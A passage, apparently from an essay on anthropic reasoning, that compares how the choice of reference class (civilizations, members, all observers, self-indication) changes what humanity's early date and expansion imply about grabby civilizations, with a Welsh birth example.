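| a random young civilization | 9 to 1 for | 100 to 1 for |
| a random member of a young civilization | 1.1 to 1 for | 100 to 1 for |
| a random observer of any kind | 1.1 to 1 for | 10,000 to 1 against |
| a random observer, with the self-indication assumption | 9 to 1 for | even |

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose the United Kingdom has 1% of the world's people and Wales has 5% of the United Kingdom's, so Wales has 0.05% of the world's. A Welsh woman's birth is the same evidence about Wales's share of the United Kingdom whether she treats herself as a random Briton or as a random human. But if she treats herself as a random Welsh person, her birth is no evidence about that share.

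The second and third rows fit this rule. Adding the members of grabby civilizations doesn't change the middle column, where the example has none, but it reverses the result in the right column. Whether grabby civilizations will fill the universe also concerns their members, so by this rule the class that leaves them out is too small. The argument from our early date therefore fails unless someone can justify excluding most of the observers it predicts.

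The size effect remains if we widen the class of individuals we count, but not if we count civilizations instead. It also disappears under the self-indication assumption, which gives extra weight to the mostly expansive galaxy because it has more observers. Simpson's prediction about body weight also fails under this assumption, so we would have no reason to expect other species to be heavier than we are.

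Only the direction of the middle column is the same in all four rows. Human expansion is never evidence that most other species are restrained. Depending on whom we count, it is either fairly good evidence that expansive species are common or almost no evidence.
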